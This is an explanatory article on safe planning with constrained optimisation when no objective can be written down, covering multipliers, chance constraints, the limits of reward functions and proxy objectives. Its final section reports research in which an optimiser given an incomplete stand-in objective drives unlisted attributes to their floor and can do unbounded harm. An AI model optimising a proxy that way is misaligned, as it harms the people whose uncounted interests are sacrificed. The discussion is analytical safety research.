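# Safe planning when the objective cannot be written down: where constrained optimisation fails and what is used instead

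## How constrained optimisation plans safely, and what it needs

Constrained optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best choice among those that meet a set of conditions. Engineers use it to plan the movements of robots and cars and to run chemical plants, because it handles safety separately from quality. The conditions rule out what must never happen, and a formula scores each remaining choice. A program called a solver then searches for the choice that scores best without breaking a condition. This works when somebody can write the formula. For many tasks now given to robots and to agents built on language models, nobody can, because the standard of a good result exists only in people's judgements or in what a trained model tends to do.

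### The standard problem

Take a household robot that has to clear the dinner table the way the family likes it, without spilling or breaking anything. A plan, written u, is the sequence of actions that the robot chooses before carrying them out: reach for the glass, lift it, carry it at a certain speed, set it down by the sink. A single action is the shortest plan. The standard problem is:

minimise J(u) subject to cᵢ(u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m

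J is the objective function, a formula or program that gives every plan one number. Here lower numbers are better, so the solver minimises J; if J measured a benefit, the solver would maximise it. Each cᵢ is a constraint, a condition that a plan must meet to count as safe. Its value is zero or more when the plan meets it. For the table, c₁ might be the distance between the robot's elbow and the nearest glass minus a two-centimetre margin, and c₂ might be the maximum safe tilt for a full bowl minus its tilt under the plan. A plan that meets all m constraints is feasible.

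Both J and the constraints depend on what a plan will do, so the solver also needs a model to predict this. A plan the solver finds feasible is feasible only according to that model, so errors in the model can make an unsafe plan look safe, however good the objective is. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose internal state has lost the position of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot has too little time left to stop. The paper adds that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

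*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), separates tasks whose statement already contains the objective J, such as reaching a goal in the least time, from tasks where an engineer has to design it, such as driving a car in a way that passengers find comfortable. In the book's racing example, J is only lap time, and the best plan runs at full throttle and steers at the physical limits. That plan correctly solves the problem as written, but it would be uncomfortable for anyone in the car.

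Planning research usually assumes this design step is done. In *A Survey of Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) make it a basic assumption that the planner knows the objective function before planning begins. Their running example is also a robot at a table, but it must stack objects so that one of them ends up as high as possible, with little effort from the arm. Height and effort are both measurable, and J is a weighted sum of the two. Success at household chores is harder to measure. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can carry out all the motions of washing a cup without establishing that the cup is clean, since cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Clearing a table to a family's liking also needs one, and it is much harder to say what a sensor should look for.

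An objective that someone has written down and a solver can use is an explicit objective. The family's liking is an implicit one.

### What a solver does with the objective

The most obvious use of J is to rank plans that the constraints cannot separate, such as two plans that both leave every glass unbroken. Zhao and colleagues observe that planners that use only goal conditions often cannot compare the quality of the plans they find.

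The solver also uses J to decide how to change the plan. A plan for an arm with seven joints over fifty time steps contains 350 numbers, far too many for a solver to try every combination. The gradient of J gives the rate at which the cost changes with each number, and a small step against the gradient lowers the cost. Repeated steps, adjusted where necessary to stay feasible, lead to a plan that no small feasible change improves. That plan may still be worse than a quite different one. The result can therefore depend on where the search started, which Zhao and colleagues count among the weaknesses of the approach.

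The least familiar use is pricing. A solver can report how much performance each safety limit costs, through a number called the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The smallest example has a plan made of one number. Let u be the speed at which the robot carries a full glass, in tenths of a metre per second. Suppose that the family's ideal pace is 3 and that the glass spills above 2:

minimise (u − 3)² subject to 2 − u ≥ 0

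Without the limit, the best speed would be u = 3, where J = 0. With it, the best feasible speed is u = 2, where J = 1. At that point the slopes of the objective and the constraint must satisfy J′(u) = λc′(u). The slope of J at 2 is 2(2 − 3) = −2 and the slope of the constraint is −1, so λ = 2. This is the gain per unit of relaxed limit. If a better gripper made 2.1 safe, J would fall from 1 to 0.81, a gain of 0.19, close to the 0.2 that λ predicts for a tenth of a unit. If the limit had been 4, the robot would still have carried the glass at 3, so λ would have been 0.

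Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive the general rule that where the lowest achievable value of the objective varies smoothly with the limits, each multiplier equals the rate at which that value falls as the corresponding limit loosens. Some problems have several valid sets of multipliers. Bertsekas (2004), in *Lagrange Multipliers with Optimal Sensitivity Properties in Constrained Optimization*, showed that the set with the smallest norm then gives the best rate of improvement per unit of constraint violation.

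The multiplier depends on the units of J, but the ranking of plans does not. Multiplying the objective by ten leaves the best speed at 2 but changes the multiplier to 20. Squaring the objective, to give (u − 3)⁴, also preserves the ranking but changes the multiplier to 4.

### Replanning, budgets and chance

A robot that computed one plan for the whole evening and followed it blindly would fail as soon as a child moved a glass. Receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, deals with this by solving the standard problem again at each step. The controller measures the current state, computes the best plan over a short horizon, and carries out only the first action. According to Gammelli and colleagues, chemical engineers took up the method in the 1970s, when their processes were slow enough for the computers of the time, and robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds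 of times a second.

With a short horizon, a plan can be feasible over its whole length and still end in a state from which no feasible plan exists. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle at speed and, because its horizon is too short, can no longer stop by the time the planner takes the obstacle into account. The usual remedy is an extra constraint on where each plan may end. For example, the table-clearing robot could accept only plans that end with whatever it is holding at rest on a flat surface. Designers also add a terminal cost to J to represent everything beyond the horizon, so the objective has to cover more than the few seconds being planned.

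Where outcomes are random, researchers often choose a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions, and judge it by averages. The constrained Markov decision process, which Altman set out in 1999, gives each step a reward for the task and a separate cost for safety. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, the return Jᵣ(π), while the expected total cost J꜀(π) stays within a budget d. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of solving it:

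minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies π of Jᵣ(π) − λ(J꜀(π) − d)

With the multiplier λ, one unit of expected safety cost counts as much as λ units of return. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's expected safety cost exceeds its limit.

An expected-cost budget limits the average over many runs, so any single run can exceed it. If the budget is 0.1 broken glasses per evening, a robot that breaks one glass every tenth evening meets it, and so does a robot that breaks nothing on ninety-nine evenings and ten glasses on the hundredth.

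A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad run instead. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require that the probability of the robot staying within a safe set of states throughout the run be at least 1 − δ. They show that a suitably chosen expected-cost constraint can imply a chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. In the glasses example, if the family demands that at least 98 evenings in 100 pass without breakage, the robot that breaks one glass every tenth evening fails, while the robot with the rare disaster passes. A chance constraint doesn't account for how bad a bad run is, so the designer must set a second limit to control large losses.

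Chance constraints are also harder to satisfy in practice. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained several methods on three simulated tasks and allowed at most 2% of runs to exceed a cost limit. A standard learning method with no safety constraint exceeded it in 31% to 69% of runs. An established constrained method, set up to limit that probability directly, still settled at 3% to 6%. Their method uses the variance of the cost as well as its mean, since the mean alone doesn't measure spread, and it settled at 0.2% to 1.6%. This caution reduced the return to 81 in a task where a simulated four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, compared with 203 for the established method and 1,321 with no constraint. Assuming that costs follow a bell curve would have sacrificed less return, but in the same task it would have put the risk about two million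 times too low.

### Four degrees of access to the objective

All of these forms contain J or a return in its place. When J is not available as a formula, a planner's options depend on what it can still find out about J.

| Access to the objective | Ranking feasible plans | Direction of search | Price of a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black box that returns a number | Yes | Yes, with many more evaluations | Yes, by solving again with the limit moved |
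| Comparisons between plans | Yes | Yes, without the gradient's size | Only relative to other constraints |
| Behaviour of a trained policy | Only under added assumptions | No | No |

With a written formula, the solver can compute gradients and exploit the formula's shape. For example, the problem can be convex if J is quadratic and the constraints are linear. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall.

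A black box returns only the value of J for any plan, not how that value was calculated. It might be a simulator, or a family member who scores each evening out of 100. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) calls this a zeroth-order oracle; a first-order oracle also returns the gradient. The solver can still rank plans by their scores. It can also find a direction of improvement by changing each number in the plan slightly and checking the score, which takes about one extra evaluation per number. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proved that for convex functions that may have sharp corners, and an accuracy that tightens as plans get longer, a plan of n numbers takes on the order of n² evaluations in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. With gradients, it would take on the order of n. For the arm with 350 numbers, that is roughly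 120,000 evaluations against 350, constants aside. That many may be feasible with a simulator, but not with a family that scores one dinner a day.

People often cannot give a reliable score but can tell which of two evenings went better. In *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, Richtárik and Mahran (2026) give a method for smooth convex objectives that, over a wide range of accuracies, needs no more comparisons than the best methods need exact values, up to logarithmic factors. The method tolerates wrong answers if each answer is right with a known probability above one half, whatever came before. A family's preferences about table-clearing are unlikely to be smooth or convex, so the result is better read as showing that comparisons carry enough information in principle than as predicting how well the method would work in a home.

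Comparisons cannot determine the size of a constraint's multiplier. J and ten times J produce the same answer to every comparison, so comparisons can reveal the direction of J's gradient but not its length. In the carrying-speed example, multipliers of 2, 20 and 4 all fit the same answers. The solver can still find the best feasible speed and tell whether a limit worsens the best achievable value of J. It can also work out that one limit's multiplier is twice another's, because rescaling J multiplies both by the same factor. But it cannot add a safety penalty to J and compare the totals, as the method for constrained Markov decision processes requires. Richtárik and Mahran met the same obstacle with a different added term, because comparisons of a function do not settle comparisons of that function plus something else.

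In the most limited case, the planner has only a base policy, a model trained to propose actions or plans, perhaps on recordings of people clearing tables. The objective is whatever those proposals reflect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions, which define a learning agent's objective, can fit the same expert demonstrations equally well, and that even unlimited demonstrations would not distinguish between them. They note that this does no harm when every function that fits leads to the same result in use.

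A safety limit can make it necessary to know more than the preferred action. Suppose a policy always carries glasses at speed 3. Its behaviour is consistent with both a family whose second choice is speed 2 and a family whose second choice is speed 4. The difference doesn't matter while speed 3 is safe, but once that speed is ruled out, the planner needs the second choice, and the recordings contain no information about it. Recordings of a policy that varies its choices contain more information. If one assumes that the policy picks better actions more often, one can rank actions by how often it picks them, but the ranking is only as good as that assumption.

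Dropping J leaves what Boyd and Vandenberghe call a feasibility problem, "minimize 0" subject to the constraints, in which all feasible plans score equally. A robot that stands still beside the table solves this problem, because it spills and breaks nothing. To get the table cleared, a planner at this degree must rely on the base policy's proposals to specify the task. It can either change a proposed action only where safety requires it, as a safety filter does, or draw many proposals and discard the unsafe ones.

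## Why an overall objective may be impossible to write

An engineer who says a task has no objective function may mean that no function ranks plans the way the family does, or that such a function exists but nobody can state it in a form a solver can use. In the first case, any learned or estimated function will misrank some plans, however much data goes into it, whereas in the second, more data can at least improve an approximation. Economists and mathematicians have mostly studied whether such a function exists, while robot designers mostly have trouble stating one.

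### Strict priorities

Suppose the family wants as little liquid spilled as possible, and compares plans by time only when they spill exactly the same amount. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because a dictionary also orders words by the first letter that differs. It ranks one plan above the other whenever two plans differ in spill or time. Yet the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents such a ranking when both quantities vary continuously. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, writes out the argument and extends it to a wider class of rankings.

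Let (s, t) denote a plan that spills s millilitres and takes t minutes, and suppose some function J reproduced the family's ranking, with lower values for better plans. For every s, the plan (s, 5) beats (s, 10) because it spills the same amount and is quicker. So J(s, 5) is less than J(s, 10), and each s has its own interval on the number line, from J(s, 5) to J(s, 10).

The intervals cannot overlap. If s is smaller than s′, even the slow plan with the smaller spill beats the quick plan with the larger one, so J(s, 10) is less than J(s′, 5), and the whole interval for s lies below the interval for s′. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers). If we choose one from each interval, different spills receive different fractions. But all the fractions can be put in a numbered list, whereas Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that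 the real numbers in an interval cannot. There are too few fractions for all the possible spills, so J cannot exist. The proof assumes only that J returns a real number, so a more complicated formula would not help.

This obstacle is less serious for a real robot. If its sensors report whole millilitres and whole seconds, and every plan takes less than 1,000 seconds, then 1000s + t ranks all the plans correctly, where s is the spill in millilitres and t is the time in seconds. The solver can also work without the overall objective J by finding the smallest achievable spill and then the quickest plan with that spill, much as some planners work through written rules in order of priority.

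Priorities cause more trouble once outcomes are uncertain, even if there are only three of them. A plan with uncertain results is a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a ranking of lotteries matches the expected value of a single function, called a utility function, exactly when it meets four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
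- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A strict priority on safety violates continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Suppose that outcome is breaking an heirloom bowl, with a penalty of 1,000,000, and that safe clearing has a penalty of 5 if it takes five minutes and 10 if it takes ten. A five-minute plan then has a lower expected penalty than a safe ten-minute plan once its chance of breaking the bowl falls below about 1 in 200,000. A larger penalty for breaking the bowl lowers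 this threshold but cannot remove it. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that rankings without continuity can still be represented numerically, by giving each outcome a list of numbers and ranking outcomes by the first number that differs. For a single unsafe outcome, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that the list needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe followed by the expected reward.

Few families can hold such a preference, because any movement near the bowl adds some risk, so under it the best plan would be to leave the table alone. People who call safety an absolute priority usually accept some very small risk, and a chance constraint expresses that better than a strict priority does.

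### Plans that nobody can rank

Completeness fails more often in ordinary life. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that being equally happy with an apple and a banana differs from having no preference between them at all. Giving each option a single number cannot represent this difference, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms.

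*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the small-improvement test to distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose plan A clears the table in 10 minutes with one loud clatter, plan B takes 6 minutes with four clatters, and the family cannot say which is better. If the family is indifferent, making A half a minute quicker would lead them to prefer A. If they still cannot say which is better after that improvement, the plans are incomparable.

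Several functions together can represent preferences that no single function can. Suppose one function adds 1 minute to a plan's time for each clatter and another adds 3, and one plan is better than another only if both functions give it a lower total. Plan A takes 10 minutes with one clatter, so its totals are 11 and 13. Plan B takes 6 minutes with four clatters, so its totals are 10 and 18. Neither plan is better, and shortening A by half a minute doesn't change that. A plan that takes 12 minutes with five clatters has totals of 17 and 27, so it is worse than both. A planner with these functions can discard bad plans, but it has no basis for choosing between A and B.

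A family that cannot rank two plans will still pick one if it has to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person in this position as weighing the considerations a little differently each time, so her answers look imperfectly rational to an observer. In the example, she picks B whenever she counts a clatter as less than 1⅓ minutes and A whenever she counts it as more. A method that learns one J from such answers will treat the variation as error around a true exchange rate, although the family has none. The comparison method of Richtárik and Mahran tolerates wrong answers, but it cannot recover a right answer for incomparable plans because none exists.

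### Safety budgets and the independence condition

A planner that uses constrained optimisation can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small decision problem, and the budget of 0.1 broken glasses per evening gives another example. A careful plan clears 10 items and breaks nothing. A hasty plan clears 20 items but breaks 0.2 glasses on average, which exceeds the budget, so the planner prefers the careful plan. If a coin toss decides each evening whether the robot carries out its plan or stands idle, the careful plan clears 5 items on average, while the hasty plan clears 10 and breaks 0.1 glasses. The hasty plan is now within the budget, so the planner prefers it. Mixing both plans with the same chance of an idle evening has reversed their order, which violates independence.

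Therefore, no utility function can reproduce the ranking that the budget and the item count produce together. Combining a safety limit and J into one expected score changes the ranking, which is a reason to keep them separate, as the standard constrained optimisation problem does.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and designers usually define the objective by assigning a number to each step. With a Markov reward function, that number depends only on the most recent state and action. The score of a run is the sum of these numbers, often with later ones counting for less. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of such a signal captures everything people mean by goals.

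In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

The same thing happens with two plates and two racks. The family doesn't mind which rack the robot uses, but both plates must go in the same one. Suppose the robot earns a reward of a for putting the first plate in the left rack and b for putting it in the right, and c and d for doing the same with the second plate. The acceptable results then score a + c and b + d, and the unacceptable ones score a + d and b + c. Each pair of scores adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable results cannot both score higher than the unacceptable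 ones.

Tasks that no reward function can express also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of the environments, some sets could not be expressed by any reward function. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. They proved that a task can have a reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, so a designer may need different rewards for the same task in two kitchens.

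Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identified three broad classes of tasks that usually cannot be expressed with a single reward. In one class, where a task involves several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, judging a policy by its worst score, and maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold.

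A Markov reward also cannot express aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that total. The remaining class, which Skalse and Abate present as new, concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as an instruction that the robot must always be able to return to its starting point. In one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write a reward based on them, but no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

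These results depend on a demanding definition of expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, it can be written. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this with a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the chosen policy would do, and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write that reward already has the policy and does not need to search for it.

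Bowling and colleagues showed exactly when a Markov reward exists for a preference ranking. The ranking must meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth, which requires that putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor, from zero to one. The family's preference about the plates fails the fifth condition because the family wants both plates in the same rack. Moving the first plate from the left rack to the right therefore reverses its preference about where the second should go, and multiplying by a factor of zero or more cannot reverse a preference.

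The plates also show that the theorems about Markov rewards rule out only a convenient form of objective. If the robot's state includes where the first plate went, a reward for matching that location solves the problem. A function J of the whole plan also solves it, where J is 0 when the plates share a rack and 1 when they do not.

### Existence without access

A defender of objective functions can also argue that a robot has only finitely many plans to choose from, because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. If the family can rank all the plans without contradiction, we can number them from best to worst and let J be a plan's number. Debreu's proof doesn't apply here, because it needs uncountably many possible spills. And if the family's preferences over lotteries meet the four conditions, the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees a utility function. So if no objective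 exists, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

The argument is sound, but a planner cannot use it. If each of the 350 numbers in the arm's plan is stored in 16 bits, there are more than 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible plans, and the numbering is a table with one entry for each. To fill in the table, somebody would first have to rank the plans, and the planner lacks that ranking.

The utility theorem has the same gap. Its continuity condition suggests measuring the utility of each outcome by asking what odds between the best and worst outcomes would be equally good. The family would have to say how high the chance of a broken bowl must be, with a perfect evening otherwise, before it would rather accept a scratched table. The theorem guarantees that consistent answers fit a function, but the family has to supply the answers.

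Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards have meaning only through the preferences they represent, so there is nothing else to measure. Bowling and colleagues add that rewards can also be hard to compute. Under the four conditions, one can always define the reward for each step as the change in utility that step brings, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

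### What stops the family from writing it down

Much of what the family wants is tacit. Its members would notice at once if the robot stacked a greasy pan on the good plates, but none of them would have thought to list this beforehand. Beuret (2025) describes a similar difficulty in surgical robotics, where the reward or cost may have no clear definition. Beuret also notes that experts who cannot score a movement numerically can often say which of two movements is safer.

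The things the family can list have no common unit. Time is measured in minutes, noise in decibels, and damage in scratches or broken glasses. J is a single number, so to combine them someone must decide how many minutes a scratch is worth. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found it hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Bowling and colleagues raise the same question about a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

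Even a good exchange rate may hold only for one evening. Noise matters more when a baby is asleep, speed matters more when guests need the table for a game, and a half-full glass is rubbish unless its owner is coming back. J can include all of these conditions, but somebody has to foresee them and the robot has to detect them. Asking people for scores as the robot works does not avoid the problem. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that the rewards people give depend on the agent's overall behaviour, not just on the step being scored. For example, an owner might praise a careful grip while the robot is still a beginner, but not comment on the same grip a month later.

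Finally, the family gives its instructions in ordinary language. "Clear the table and don't wake the baby" joins two goals with "and", but two cost functions can't be added until someone decides how much weight to give each. Combining the behaviour for each goal doesn't work either. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows two routes to a large cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes can send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. A planner that has only the behaviour of trained policies has the same problem when it must pursue two goals at once.

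These problems affect safety limits less. Beuret argues that constraints are often easier to learn than rewards, because they carry over better between tasks and vary less with personal style. A learner has to find only the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, not explain everything an expert does. For example, two families may disagree about what a well-cleared table looks like but agree that the robot must not drop a knife near a child.

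### When the planner cannot use a written objective

Sometimes people can write down an objective that the software still cannot use. One example comes from the Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL), a collection of programs that find paths for robots. According to OMPL's *Optimal Planning*, the library stores a path's cost as a single number to save computing time, so it cannot exactly represent an objective that combines a short path with the largest possible minimum clearance. Minimum clearance is the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle along the path.

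A planner builds a path from pieces, which makes it difficult to combine length and clearance into a single cost. The lengths of the pieces add up, but the clearance of a path is the smallest clearance along it. Suppose the cost is length minus minimum clearance, both in metres. One partial path is 2.0 metres long with a clearance of 0.5, and another is 1.6 metres long with a clearance of 0.1, so both cost 1.5. If each is extended by a metre with a clearance of 0.1, the first costs 3.0 − 0.1 = 2.9 and the second costs 2.6 − 0.1 = 2.5. The planner therefore cannot work out the new cost from the old cost and the added piece alone.

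OMPL suggests an approximation that penalises the robot at every point according to its clearance there. This changes which paths count as good. If the penalty per metre is one divided by the clearance in metres, a one-metre path with 0.1 metres of clearance has a penalty of 10, while a ten-metre path with 0.5 metres of clearance has a penalty of 20, so the shorter path is preferred despite its tighter clearance.

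*Generalizing Multi-Objective Search via Objective-Aggregation Functions* (Peer, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact remedy. Its planner tracks several numbers for each partial path, called hidden objectives, and an aggregation function computes from them the quantities that matter for a finished path. In OMPL's example, the planner would track length and minimum clearance separately and combine them at the end.

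One example is a robot arm that reaches for a milk carton in a crowded refrigerator without knowing exactly where the obstacles are. The planner records the highest collision risk for each obstacle, because the risks from passing the same obstacle twice are not independent. Suppose one partial path has a risk of 0.3 from a jar and another has a risk of 0.2 from a bottle. Both continue along a stretch with a risk of 0.9 from the jar. The first path ends with a total risk of 0.9, and the second with 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. A planner that compared only total risk halfway would have discarded the first path, even though it ends up safer.

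With 12 obstacles in the refrigerator, their method found the full set of best trade-offs between length and risk in 152 seconds, while a standard method that treated every hidden objective as a separate goal had not finished after 1,500 seconds. The speedup was up to 5,000-fold for a simulated robot moving among obstacles on a plane, about fivefold for a surgical robot, and twofold to tenfold for routes on paved and unpaved roads.

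The result is a set of plans that no other plan beats on every count, so somebody still has to choose among them. The road problems produced 45 or more routes for each pair of endpoints. This could help at the dinner table, because the family could pick a plan without stating how many minutes avoiding a clatter is worth. But the planner can trade off only quantities that somebody has written down, and a rule such as keeping greasy pans off the good plates has no effect until somebody thinks to add it.

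## What goes wrong when a stand-in objective is optimised

A designer who cannot write down what the family wants can still give the solver a stand-in objective to minimise. It might be a sum of minutes and clatters with hand-picked weights, a function fitted to recordings or to people's choices, or a formula that a language model writes from an ordinary request. Every stand-in scores some plans wrongly, and optimisation makes these errors matter more. A plan can get the best score because it is good or because the stand-in omits what is bad about it, and a solver that searches widely enough will find plans of both kinds.

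### Weighted sums

Suppose the robot has three plans for clearing the table. The fast plan causes no delay but makes 10 clatters, the balanced plan takes 6 minutes longer and makes 6 clatters, and the silent plan takes 10 minutes longer and makes none. A weighted sum multiplies the minutes of delay by a weight w between 0 and 1 and the clatters by 1 − w, so the totals are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. The totals of the fast and silent plans add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less, which is below the balanced plan's 6. Minimising the weighted sum therefore never selects the balanced plan, whatever the weights, even if the family would choose it every time.

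The balanced plan loses because the robot adds the two costs. If the robot minimised the larger cost instead, the plans would score 10, 6 and 10, and it would choose the balanced plan. It would also choose that plan if it minimised delay subject to a limit of 7 clatters. But to choose either method, the designer must already know that the family dislikes extremes. If the family cares only about averages, using the weighted sum is not a mistake. A robot that tossed a coin each evening between the fast and silent plans would average 5 minutes of delay and 5 clatters, which beats the balanced plan on both counts.

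Weights that work in one situation can also fail in another. In the earlier example, the robot carried a full glass, the ideal speed was 3 and the glass spilled above 2. Suppose the designer replaces the speed limit with a penalty of w for each unit of speed above 2. In tests, w = 2 is just enough to hold the robot at 2. Then guests are waiting, and the ideal speed rises to 5. The robot minimises (u − 5)² + 2(u − 2) for speeds above 2, so it chooses a speed of 4, twice what is safe. Holding it at 2 would take a weight of 6.

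The weight that passed the tests was the Lagrange multiplier for that situation, and a multiplier changes whenever the rest of the problem does. A limit of 2 would not have needed to change. The designer could set the penalty at 1,000, but it would then act as a constraint. That doesn't work for delay and noise, because the family wants to trade some of each for the other, and a very large weight on either would prevent that.

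### Objectives that leave something out

Even well-chosen weights cover only what is on the designer's list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete list does serious harm. Its model describes the state of the world by L attributes, each with a minimum value. A person's utility U rises with every attribute, but so does the use of resources, which are limited. The robot is given a stand-in objective that counts fewer than L attributes, and it raises that objective as far as resources allow.

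Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The stand-in includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, that diversity and well-being start at 7, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Utility is then 16 at the start. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The stand-in can still be increased, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

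If the optimisation settles anywhere, it settles with every uncounted attribute at its floor of zero. While one of them is above that floor, the robot can lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and get a better score.

That may be tolerable if the floors are high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss has no limit under two conditions:

- *Compactness*: for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.
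- *A low floor*: at least one uncounted attribute can fall far enough.

Then, for any given level of utility, the robot ends up below it if the floor is low enough, whichever attributes the designer counts and whatever algorithm the robot uses. If compactness fails, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The worst likely result for a robot at a dinner table is broken dishes, but a software agent that can spend money or delete files can do much more harm.

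Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid this problem, on the added assumptions that utility is concave and the resource limit is convex. If the robot does not change any attribute that the stand-in omits, any gain in a suitably chosen stand-in also increases utility. The difficulty is that the robot has to avoid changing things that nobody listed.

Another approach is to let the person replace the stand-in at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot can waste resources, because it could do unlimited damage before the first update. The safest choice is then to switch it off at once. If the robot lowers uncounted attributes only to free resources for counted ones, the person can count whichever attributes are currently worth most per unit of resource, and small enough steps are sure to help. Combining the two approaches, by updating the stand-in and holding uncounted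 attributes fixed between updates, leads to the best possible state.

How much would a designer have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound:

information needed ≥ D(v ‖ q) / p

Here v is the lowest acceptable performance, and q is roughly the performance of an agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(v ‖ q) measures how far apart v and q are when treated as probabilities. The number p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. For v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes.

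A designer could easily supply that much information, so the result is alarming only if the numbers are more extreme. Marklund and colleagues argue that they would be for an agent that maintains a company's software. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives because it may be unable to reach any given one.

The result is weakest on generalisation, because the main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and the researchers argue that the bound stays large if outcomes in the same group are reachable in the same circumstances. But if a broad group such as "table clear, nothing broken" is nearly always reachable, p is close to 1, and the same v and q give a bound of about 2.3 bits.

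### Plans at the edge of the constraints

Errors in the constraints also matter more when a solver chooses the plan. The best speed for the full glass was exactly 2 because the score kept improving up to that limit. Whenever a constraint has a nonzero multiplier, the best plan lies on its boundary. If the glass actually spills at 1.9, the optimised plan spills it every time. A robot that chose its speed at random between 0 and 2 would spill it only 5% of the time, and a person who always carries glasses at 1.5 would never discover the error.

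The risk that a plan breaks a true limit grows with the number of boundaries it touches. Suppose the best plan touches ten, and the designer has placed each limit slightly wrong, with equal and independent chances of being too strict or too lax. The chance that none is too lax is 1 in 1,024. Safety margins reduce the risk but worsen the best achievable objective value, at a rate given by the Lagrange multipliers.

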